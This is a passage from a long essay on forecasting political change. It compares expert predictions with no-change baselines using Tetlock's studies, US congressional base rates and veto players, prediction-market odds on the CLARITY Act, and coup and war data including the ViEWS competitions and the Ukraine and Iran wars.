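This is positive, meaning the expert does worse, whenever f is more than twice p. An expert who overstates the chance of change more than twofold can therefore do worse than a rule that always predicts no change. This is easy to do with rare events. An expert who says 15% when the true chance is 5% is right that the event is unlikely, but still does worse than the rule.

The experts were generally ready to predict change, but this did not help them with the Soviet Union, because a forecaster also has to know where to expect change. Caplan's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* describes the study that included the 1988 question. Across its questions, experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

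The experts stayed confident after their forecasts failed. Some who had expected the Soviet Union to survive said they had been almost right, since the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 could have saved communism. Experts who had forecast correctly very rarely admitted they had been almost wrong. Tetlock collected seven such defences. An expert who wrongly predicted an upheaval can say that it is only late, that it nearly happened, that an outside shock prevented it, or that overestimating the danger was the right mistake to make. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock recounts how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used several of these defences when nobody found the weapons they had predicted.

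Some of these defences are reasonable. Anyone who gave Quebec's secession a 40% chance could fairly point to the 1995 result, and one outcome can't prove a 40% forecast wrong. Over many questions, though, the near misses should even out. LeCompte reports that only implausibly generous credit for near misses closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues rescored a set of border forecasts as if Quebec had seceded, and the scores got only slightly worse.

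Tetlock also measured how stubbornly experts held their views. They had said in advance how much an outcome would count for or against their view of the world, so he could calculate how much Bayes' rule required them to change their confidence in it. After a failed forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%, though hedgehogs made 80% of it after a successful one. For example, if a failure should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

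### Forecasts over ten and twenty-five years

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also ran a small side project with longer deadlines. He, Karvetski and colleagues published the results after the last questions resolved in 2022. Forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. In the paper's direct comparison, the forecasters mostly beat a no-change forecast. The no-change forecast's average Brier score equals the share of cases that changed.

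| Question | Deadline | No change | Base rate | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

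The specialists beat the base-rate rule on every deadline except the shortest nuclear one, even though the rule had the unfair advantage of using the frequencies that later turned out to be correct. They could tell which countries were more likely to change. On the 25-year questions, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

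These results come from very few people and events. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part over the two rounds, and India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the changes in nuclear status. Tetlock also left out places such as Iceland, where a no-change forecast would have been safe, because he wanted questions on which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. This made the test harder for the no-change rule than a list of all countries would have.

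On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and both groups underestimated the probability of change, which is the opposite of the error in the main study. The answer scale may partly explain this, since it moved in steps of ten percentage points and forecasters were told to round very small chances down to zero. About 65% of all answers were zeros. Tetlock has also said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. This fits the table, where the no-change forecast does worse over longer periods, but it doesn't fit the low border forecasts at five years.

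### What the Good Judgment Project added

The main study had measured ordinary performance, since its experts were anonymous and had no prize for accuracy or public ranking to compete for. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a competition in which five research teams forecast the answers to hundreds of geopolitical questions over four years. Most deadlines were between a month and a year away. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, work in teams or trade in a prediction market.

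Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the project's best combined forecast beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the other research teams by 40%. Kokotajlo puts the margin over the control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These percentages appear to refer to Brier scores, so a 60% margin would mean a score of 0.08 if the control group scored 0.20.

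Statistical methods of combining forecasts gave the largest single gain, about 35% over a plain average. One method pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, on the theory that people who hold different information are each too cautious. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data suggested this step had worked by luck.

The training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6% to 11%. It covered the use of base rates and other habits, such as averaging several estimates. When trained forecasters explained a forecast and labelled the principles they had used, only the use of reference classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo notes that this may be partly because questions with an obvious reference class are easier.

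Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, far more than chance would produce. Superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers forecasting 100 days ahead.

Neither account gives the share of questions that ended in the status quo, or a score for a no-change forecast, but the published scores allow a rough comparison. On the scale used here, a middling volunteer in the second year scored about 0.16 and the best individual 0.07. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a no-change forecast would have beaten the middling volunteer if fewer than 16% of them ended in change, and the best individual if fewer than 7% did. It is quite possible that fewer than 16% did, which would explain why Hewitt found that favouring no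 change beat most rivals. A share below 7% is unlikely, because a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. So the best forecasters very probably did better than if they had always bet on the status quo.

The volunteers' errors also qualify the status-quo argument. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues found that underreacting to news was a bigger problem than overreacting, though the volunteers did both, so a forecaster can start from the right base rate and then stay near it for too long.

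### Whether the comparison is fair

Whoever writes a three-way question can make the status quo the right answer more often by widening the middle band. If the middle band in Collins's growth question had run from 0% to 5%, "about the same" would have been right in most years for most rich countries. But the experts saw the bands before they answered and could have given the middle one a higher probability, so the excess probability they put on change was an error however wide the band was. The effect of question design is a stronger objection to general claims that the no-change rule forecasts well, since the rule did badly once Tetlock selected countries where change was plausible.

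A more serious complaint is that an average over thousands of questions gives little weight to the few that matter most. Tetlock's nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack between 1997 and 2007 at 5%, while other forecasters put it at 13%. No attack came, so the specialists got better scores. If there had been one, they would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better), and few people would have cared that they had been right about Pakistan.

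Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend a different measure for such questions, the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gives every upheaval a 1% chance and another gives every upheaval 20%. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster needs about nine uneventful questions to catch up with the second after one missed collapse. Under the logarithmic score, it takes about 14. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes complacency more heavily, but experts who predict upheaval everywhere still score poorly. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for bold predictions that came true made up for the hedgehogs' many misses.

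Experts may also be better at explaining events than at predicting when they will happen. Tetlock largely agrees, and told Knowledge at Wharton that they are good at asking questions and imagining possible futures. A structural engineer can explain why a house on a steep slope is in danger without knowing which storm will bring it down. But the engineer should be able to say which houses are in more danger. Tetlock's nuclear specialists could make that kind of comparison between countries, while the border specialists did no better than other forecasters. Explanations offered after the event are much weaker evidence of understanding, because Tetlock found that experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

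## Constitutional amendments and bills in the United States Congress

In Tetlock's study, always predicting more of the same was slightly more accurate than the average expert, but that result doesn't explain why governments change so little. In the United States Congress, much of the reason is the rules on who must agree before a law or the Constitution can change. Congress also counts proposals, including those that fail, so forecasters can calculate base rates.

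### Amendments to the Constitution

An amendment normally needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. According to the U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution*, there were about 11,985 proposals between 1789 and January 2025. Only 27 became part of the Constitution, or about one in 444.

Nearly all the proposed amendments that failed did so in Congress. The National Constitution Center counts 33 amendments that Congress sent to the states, which ratified 27 of them, or 82%. The base rate of ratification is therefore 0.2% for all proposed amendments and 82% for those that Congress has approved. The second figure is probably too high for a new amendment, since the last two that Congress approved both failed. These were the equal rights amendment of 1972 and a 1978 amendment that would have given residents of the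 District of Columbia voting representation in Congress. According to the Pew Research Center (2018), only 16 states had ratified the 1978 amendment when its seven-year limit ran out.

Members often file identical resolutions, so the 11,985 proposals used to calculate the 0.2% contain far fewer distinct ideas. Counting two-year Congresses instead avoids this problem. None of the 23 Congresses from 1979 to January 2025 sent an amendment to the states. Laplace's rule turns 0 out of 23 into 1 out of 25, which gives a chance of about 4% that a given Congress will approve any amendment. The chance for a specific amendment is lower, and the states would still have to ratify it.

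### How a bill's chances rise as it advances

Ordinary bills succeed slightly more often than proposed amendments. In the Congress of 2021–22, members introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions, and 362 became public laws, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). That is 2.4%, and the same calculation gives 2.4% to 3.9% for each of the previous four Congresses.

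These rates are a fair starting point for a newly introduced bill, including one on AI, but not for a bill that has already advanced. Most bills never get out of committee. During the 2013–14 Congress, Time reported that 9.9% of bills had cleared a committee, which was close to the average. About 3.3% of that Congress's bills became law, so a bill that cleared committee had at most about a one-in-three chance of becoming law, and somewhat less because some laws skip the committee stage. The Congressional Record (2026) allows a similar calculation for later stages. In 2024 the Senate passed 191 of its own bills, the House passed 83 Senate bills, and 78 Senate bills became law.

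| Reference class | Share that became law |
|---|---|
| All bills, 2021–22 | 2.4% |
| Bills that cleared a committee, 2013–14 | at most 33% |
| Bills that passed the House, 2021–22 | at most 41% |
| Senate bills that passed the Senate, 2024 | about 41% |
| Senate bills that passed both chambers, 2024 | about 94% |

The 2024 figures are approximate, because some of the bills enacted that year had passed a chamber the year before. The classes also mix trivial bills with important ones. A 2023 law that amends the hunting and fishing rights of a single group of tribes in Oregon has little in common with a 600-page bill that an industry has fought over for years.

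Congress can also change a lot while passing few laws. It enacted 906 public laws in 1947–48 and 362 in 2021–22, but their total page count almost quadrupled because leaders now combine many measures into a few very long bills. A proposal can therefore fail as a separate bill and still become law as part of another.

The deadline matters here too. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws for that Congress's first session, in 2023, and the Archives list 240 for its second. A forecaster who assumed a constant monthly rate would have overestimated a bill's chances of becoming law in the first year and underestimated them in the second.

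### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the best-known account of why legislation stalls in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change before it can happen. Each veto player will agree only to changes it prefers to the status quo, so a proposal can succeed only if all of them prefer it to the status quo.

Suppose the government spends $50 billion a year on a programme. The House majority wants to spend $70 billion, the president $60 billion, and the senator whose vote would complete the necessary majority $55 billion. If each cares only about getting the budget as close as possible to their own ideal, each will accept any amount closer to that ideal than $50 billion.

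| Veto player | Ideal budget | Budgets preferred to $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| House majority | $70 billion | $50–90 billion |
| President | $60 billion | $50–70 billion |
| Deciding senator | $55 billion | $50–60 billion |

The House and the president on their own could agree on any budget between $50 billion and $70 billion. The senator's veto cuts that range to $50–60 billion. If the senator's ideal were $45 billion, the senator would accept only budgets between $40 billion and $50 billion, so spending would stay at $50 billion even though the House and the president want much more.

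Adding a veto player can never widen the range, because a proposal must still satisfy everyone who already had a veto. But it doesn't always narrow the range. For example, a fourth player whose ideal budget is $65 billion would accept anything from $50 billion to $80 billion, which includes every budget the other three could agree on.

Greater distance between the players also makes change harder. When the lowest ideal is $55 billion and the highest is $70 billion, no existing budget between those figures can change, because the player who wants the least would oppose any increase and the player who wants the most would oppose any cut. If the ideals spread to $40 billion and $90 billion, every budget in that wider range is stuck. Consistent with this, the Amendments Project's *Rewriting the Constitution* blames widening polarization for making the U.S. Constitution "effectively un-amendable"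 since the 1970s. India's parliament can pass many constitutional amendments without the states' approval, and Pew Research Center counted 101 amendments in that constitution's first 69 years.

The model is easier to use after the event than before it. Forecasters rarely know exactly what each player wants, and politicians trade across issues, so the reluctant senator might accept a bigger budget in return for a bridge at home. An election can also quickly change the model's prediction. If the senator who wants $45 billion is replaced by one who wants $65 billion, the three players can agree on any budget up to $70 billion.

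### Multiplying the stages

A major bill might have to get through seven stages: a House vote, two Senate committees, a Senate vote to begin debate, a Senate vote on the bill itself, a second House vote on the Senate's version, and the president's signature. If the bill has an 80% chance at each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or 21%. Someone who follows the bill one stage at a time will think at every point that it is likely to succeed.

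However, the stages aren't independent, because many of the same people and interests affect all of them. Suppose three-quarters of such bills have broad support and pass each stage 96% of the time, while the other quarter lack it and pass each stage only 32% of the time. The average bill still has an 80% chance at the first stage, since 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80. But its chance of getting through all seven is

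0.75 × 0.96⁷ + 0.25 × 0.32⁷ ≈ 0.56

which is well over twice the earlier answer. Most of the weak bills drop out early, so a bill that has passed the first stage has a 90% chance at the second, and one that has passed two has a 94% chance at the third. The correct method is to multiply these conditional chances, each of which takes the earlier successes into account. Multiplying seven separate 80% guesses makes a popular bill look hopeless.

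Dependence between stages can also lower the overall probability. If the concessions that win over a committee drive away votes on the Senate floor, success in committee makes failure on the floor more likely, and the overall probability can fall below 21%.

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage ignores that sponsors can sometimes retry a stage that failed. The GENIUS Act of 2025 set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers must redeem for a fixed amount of money. It needed 60 votes to begin debate in the Senate and got 48, with 49 against, according to Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture* (2025). Less than two weeks later the Senate held the same vote again, and the bill got through by 66 to 32 and later became law. If each attempt at a stage has a 60% chance of success, two independent attempts raise the chance of passing it to 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

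### Long stability and sudden jumps

Veto players explain why policy stays the same, but American policy also changes abruptly. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most policies to specialists who like them roughly as they are. Then a crisis or a new view of the subject draws in outsiders, and the specialists lose control. In one of the book's main cases, the industry and its regulators controlled American nuclear power policy for two decades, until safety worries drew in congressional critics, courts and state governments.

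The budget example shows how the two theories fit together. If the players' ideal budgets are $45 billion, $60 billion and $70 billion, a budget of $50 billion cannot change. Suppose a crisis adds $35 billion to everyone's ideal. The most reluctant player now wants $80 billion and will accept anything up to $110 billion, so the budget may more than double in one step after years without change.

Jones and Baumgartner, with James True, tested the idea on yearly percentage changes in categories of federal spending since the Second World War. If budgets responded smoothly to many small pressures, the changes should have followed a bell curve. They found far more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones. Jones and other colleagues later found that this pattern was stronger in spending than in election results or the subjects of congressional hearings,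 which would be expected if each additional layer of consent delays change further.

A made-up programme shows how different the two patterns are. Suppose its budget changes by 2% in 19 years out of 20 and by 60% in the other. A bell curve with the same overall spread would put the change within 3% in only about one year in six, and above 40% in about one year in 300. This programme's budget changes by more than 40% in one year in 20. A forecast of no change would be nearly right in 95% of years, but a forecaster who concluded from those years that large changes are impossible would be badly wrong in the other 5%.

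Amendments have also come in clusters. The states ratified ten in 1791, three between 1865 and 1870, four between 1913 and 1920, and four between 1961 and 1971. These periods cover 26 years and account for 21 of the 27 amendments. Clusters are easy to find in hindsight, but the first two followed the founding of the republic and the Civil War, when one would expect the usual obstacles to be weakest.

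Whole constitutions are less durable than the American example suggests. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. If half are gone after 19 years and the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance of replacement is 1 − 0.5^(1/19), or about 3.6%, which rises to 31% over ten years and 84% over fifty. A forecast that a country will keep its constitution is therefore very safe almost everywhere over one year, but usually wrong over fifty.

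The risk varies between countries, and constitutions in Western Europe have lasted much longer than those in Latin America. Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, presumably because governments can adjust them instead of replacing them. The United States is an exception. Its constitution is very hard to amend and is the oldest still in force, although courts have reinterpreted its text.

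Both lines of research are therefore compatible with giving any specific change a low probability in any one year, but not with the stronger claim that changes will be small when they come or will never come.

### The CLARITY Act

In 2026 traders on prediction markets thought for a time that Congress would probably pass the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act). The bill would split oversight of cryptocurrencies between two federal agencies and give most of it to the smaller one, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Critics saw this as the industry's way of avoiding heavy scrutiny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

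The bill started well. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour (Axios, *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill*, 2025). It also had the support of President Trump and the crypto industry. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fairshake, the industry's main network of political action committees, had $193 million for the midterm elections.

The bill had a harder time in the Senate. In January 2026 the Banking Committee postponed work on it hours after leading crypto companies withdrew their support for a revised text, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The Agriculture Committee approved its part later that month without any Democratic votes. The Banking Committee approved the bill in May by 15 votes to 9, and the price on Polymarket jumped.

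Several crypto and market news sites recorded the prices: Octagon AI in April, Islam's *CLARITY Act Odds Slide as Traders Weigh a Tougher Senate Path* in May, DailyCoin's *Prediction Markets Fade CLARITY ACT Odds After This Senate Move* in June, Forkast (2026) in July, and The Defiant's *Traders Push CLARITY Act Odds Into 2027 After Thune Skips Cloture Filing* (2026) in August.

| Time in 2026 | Polymarket's chance of enactment in 2026 |
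|---|---|
| Peak before late April | over 80% |
| Late April | 44% |
| After the Banking Committee's vote in May | 73–75% |
| Later in May | 56% |
| Early June | 55% |
| Mid-July | 47% |
| Early August | 15.5% |

The May price looks too high even without hindsight. At most 41% of the bills that passed the House in 2021–22 became law, and this one was more contentious than most. It still needed a Senate vote to begin debate, a Senate vote on the bill, the House's agreement to the Senate's changes and the president's signature, all before the end of December. A 75% chance of completing all four steps would require an average chance of about 93% for each. Only two Democrats had supported the bill in committee, and it needed at least seven on the Senate floor.

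A forecaster could also have gone wrong by using an official base rate from the wrong reference class. In 2021–22, 270 of the Senate's 289 votes to end or limit debate (93%) succeeded. But most of those votes were on nominations, which need only a simple majority, so the 93% rate doesn't apply to a disputed bill that needs 60 votes.

The prices were also inconsistent with each other. In early June, DailyCoin reported prices of about 55% on Polymarket and about 38% on its rival Kalshi. Kalshi's contract covered any law on the structure of crypto markets, so its price should have been at least as high as Polymarket's, which covered only this bill. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi for 38 cents and No on Polymarket for 45 cents would have spent 83 cents and been almost certain to collect at least a dollar. The quotes may come from different moments, and not everyone can trade on both sites,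 but a gap this large is a reason not to treat either price as a precise probability.

The main obstacle was Trump's crypto business. Many of the Democrats whose votes the bill needed wanted rules to stop the president and other officials from profiting from the industry. In July, Republicans added ethics language that covered the president, but Roll Call reported in *Revised GOP crypto package doesn’t assuage Democrats’ concerns* (2026) that this did not satisfy Democrats. A Democratic and a Republican senator then proposed to bar federal elected officials from issuing digital assets and to make them sell related holdings or put them in a blind trust. Crypto in America reported in *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) that the White House had not replied by 10 September. At least two Republicans were also expected to vote no, which raised the number of Democrats needed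 to nine.

In Tsebelis's terms, there may have been no ethics clause that both the president and nine Democrats preferred to having no law. The bill's leading sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, said instead that Democrats "moved the goal posts" after Republicans had met their demands, according to the Associated Press' *Lummis blasts Democrats after Senate blocks cryptocurrency regulation she long touted* (2026). The election gave Democrats a reason to do that. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, had told the party to campaign on Trump and alleged corruption, and a deal with the president on crypto would have weakened that message. The two explanations are compatible, since an approaching election can change what a veto player will accept.

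The Senate also had little time. Steptoe, another law firm, attributes the delay partly to disputes over rewards for cryptocurrency deposits and over merging the two committees' texts, and the Senate then left for a recess of more than a month. In August analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen gave the bill a 25% chance of becoming law in the next few months, according to The Block's *What's next for the Clarity Act* (2026). On 15 September the motion to begin debate failed, as traders had expected for weeks. It got 49 votes, with 50 against, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

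The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Lummis was still pressing for passage in mid-November, but Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought passage unlikely and a Democratic rewrite in the next Congress more likely. The GENIUS Act's sponsors did reverse a failed vote, but they had almost 20 months left before the same Congress ended.

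Some traders had already moved their bets to a later date. In early August, Kalshi's prices implied a 22% chance of a crypto market law by the end of 2026, 43% by the end of June 2027 and 65% by the end of 2027. A Democratic version would count under that contract, so Congress may still regulate crypto markets, but later than people expected.

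## Wars, coups and the fall of governments

Congress changes little partly because so many people can block a bill. Wars and coups are also rare in any one country and year, even though far fewer people can block them. An autocrat can order an invasion almost alone, and a group of officers can seize a presidential palace without anyone else's approval.

### How often coups and wars happen

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a widely used list of coups. It covers open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other insiders to unseat the person running the government. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The updated list has 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024, about half of which succeeded.

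*Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites Archigos, a dataset on political leaders that records about 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them by coup. The usual source for wars between states is the Correlates of War project, which counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It lists 95 from 1816 to 2007, 38 of them after 1945.

| Event | Dataset and period | Approximate yearly rate |
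|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt in a given country | Powell and Thyne, 1950–2024 | 4% |
| Successful coup in a given country | Powell and Thyne, 1950–2024 | 2% |
| Irregular exit of a given country's leader | Archigos, 1945–2015 | 1.5% |
| New war between states, worldwide | Correlates of War, 1946–2007 | 0.6 wars |
| New war between two given states | Correlates of War, 1946–2007 | 1 in 30,000 |

The last row divides 0.6 wars a year among the roughly 18,000 pairs that today's countries can form.

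These rates depend on definitions. Powell and Thyne's list has more successful coups than Archigos has irregular exits of every kind, though the two cover periods of similar length. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois also counts conspiracies the authorities thwarted, which gives a still higher rate. Most leaders leave by regular routes, such as losing an election or reaching a term limit, so a forecaster asked whether a prime minister will be gone by December should check the election calendar before the data on coups.

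Coup rates also vary widely between countries. Sudan has had 17 coup attempts since independence in 1956, or about one every four years. Western Europe, made up mostly of rich democracies, has had no successful coup since Portugal's in 1974. For those roughly 900 country-years without one, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of about 0.1% per country. A recent coup is a warning sign of another. Soldiers in Mali seized power in August 2020 and again nine months later, and Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022. Rates also change over time. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen coups in the decade to 2010, a yearly rate about half the average since 1950.

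Low-level violence is much more common than war. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. That count evidently includes criminal violence, because Mexico ranks sixth.

### The ViEWS competitions

Wars and periods of peace both tend to continue once they start. Two forecasting competitions provide the strictest test of whether anyone can predict better than by assuming that they will. The competitions were held as part of ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

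In the 2020–21 competition, teams forecast how much monthly deaths from conflicts involving a government would change in African countries and in small squares of territory. *United They Stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. The organisers have given two different accounts of how the models compared with a no-change forecast. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) says that models could beat a baseline at predicting changes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) says that the no-change forecast beat most of the 2020–21 models on common measures.

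Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, show how much the evaluation of conflict forecasts depends on the measure. They compared forecasts for African countries from 2017 to 2019, made two to seven months ahead, on two scores for which lower is better. One is the average squared error. The other, TADDA, adds a penalty to the size of the error when a forecast points in the wrong direction.

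| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS ensemble (a weighted combination of models) | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Average of the last nine months | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Last nine months, adjusted to suit TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The ensemble's squared error was 30% lower than that of the no-change forecast, but its TADDA score was 3% worse. No entry in the competition beat the no-change forecast on TADDA.

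A made-up example shows why. The competition measured change on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0 to 19 deaths counts as 3. Suppose a peaceful country has a 10% chance of such a rise and a 90% chance of no change. The average outcome is 0.3, so a forecaster who sees the danger might predict 0.3.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
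| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

In the real data, 72% of the changes were exactly zero, so a score based mainly on absolute error was bound to favour a rule that always predicts zero. The competition's judges therefore relied mainly on squared error, which favours forecasters who saw the danger.

The nine-month average uses only a country's recent death counts, yet its squared error was within 3% of the ensemble's, and it was slightly more accurate for forecasts two to four months ahead. Most of the improvement over the no-change forecast came from not relying on a single month's count.

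The 13 teams in the 2023–24 competition were asked for probabilities instead of single numbers. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, so a single number can't distinguish them. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to counts. When a forecast is a single number, the score is the number of deaths by which the forecast was wrong. Hegre and colleagues published worldwide country-level scores for several simple rules, each of which used data up to October of the previous year.

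| Year | No deaths anywhere | Last known month continues | Spread of the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |

The middle column is the no-change forecast. Its very poor score for 2023 probably comes from Ethiopia, where fighting in the Tigray region was intense in October 2022 but the two sides signed a truce on 2 November. The rule used October's deaths as its forecast for every month of 2023. All three rules did badly in 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and the one that predicted no deaths anywhere did least badly.

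A German team produced the winning entry for July 2024 to June 2025 for squares of territory in Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 km across. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report that their main model beat the best simple rule every year in tests on 2018 to 2023, by between 0.3% and 10%. The margin was smallest in 2021 and 2022, the deadliest years. They argue from simulations that a small margin can reflect a sizeable improvement, because more than 99% of squares have no deaths in a typical month and any method gets those right. But their model was much better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence would occur. Before serious violence broke out in one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths there below 1%.

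### How an average hides the outbreaks

Suppose 15 of 100 countries are at war, and over the next year war begins in two more and ends in two of the 15. A no-change forecast is right about 96 countries, but it misses all four changes, which are what a diplomat would most want to know about.

Some scoring rules penalize a missed outbreak of violence much more than others. Suppose one forecaster sees no chance of violence in a peaceful country next month, and a second gives a 1% chance of 100 deaths. If 100 people die, the competition's main measure gives the first forecaster a penalty of 100 and the second a penalty only slightly smaller, 100 × 0.99², or 98. The competition also used a version of the logarithmic score, on which the penalties would be about 10 and 6.5. If nothing happens, the warning adds about 0.015 points to the second forecaster's logarithmic penalty, so the benefit of catching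 one outbreak offsets about 240 quiet months of warnings.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, several people forecast the attack with approximate dates. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told Military Times in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack by late January or early February. On 3 December the Washington Post reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

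Many well-informed people disagreed. In late January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked foreign leaders not to spread panic. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin. The French had taken the inside view, reasoning about causes rather than relying on a base rate. They were right that the war would be very costly but wrong to assume that Putin saw the cost as they did.

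Russia's own record was the right place to start, rather than a rate of 1 in 30,000. Russia had sent troops against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, two of the previous 30 years, or about 7% a year. Suppose a forecaster in late 2021 started at 5% for the coming winter, or odds of 1 to 19. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine that spring and then withdrawn many of them, so a new build-up was weak evidence on its own. If a build-up was four times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff, the odds rose to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

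Then, in late January, Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. Blood spoils, and an army that is only bluffing has little use for it. If that report was five times as likely if Russia was going to invade as if it was not, even given the troops already there, the odds of an invasion rose to 20 to 19, or just over 50%. These ratios are guesses, but a forecaster who asked what Russia would need only for a real war had good reason to go well above the base rate weeks before the attack.

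### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A pair of countries that has recently exchanged fire is far more likely to do so again than an average pair. Israel and Iran first attacked each other openly in April 2024, and did so again in October 2024 and June 2025. Two further rounds in the 22 months before the 2026 war imply about a 9% chance of a new round each month, or 25% over three months. Given this history, another attack was a real possibility in early 2026, though a long war was less likely because most rounds were short.

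Iran was already a big story in June 2025, when traders on prediction markets put the chance of American strikes there at 58%. Seven B-2 bombers were already on their way, according to Asterisk. The magazine also argues that prediction markets are good at tracking known dangers but poor at detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders.

Statistical models had less information to work with. On 10 December 2025 PRIO published the ViEWS forecast of the places that would have the most battle deaths in 2026: Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. The list closely follows where people were already dying. It omits Iran, though this is not clearly a miss, since a country can be at war without being in the top five.

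Some AI models anticipated escalation before the fighting began. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave several language models only the news available at each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. All the models had finished training before the war, so they could not have memorised the outcome. But the researchers picked this crisis because it had turned into a war. A test that also included crises that did not escalate would show how often the models predict escalation that never happens.

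### Predicted consequences that did not arrive

People who correctly foresee a war often also forecast a quick and dramatic ending. In early February 2022, American media reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Russian troops never took the city, and they withdrew from the area around it within six weeks of invading.

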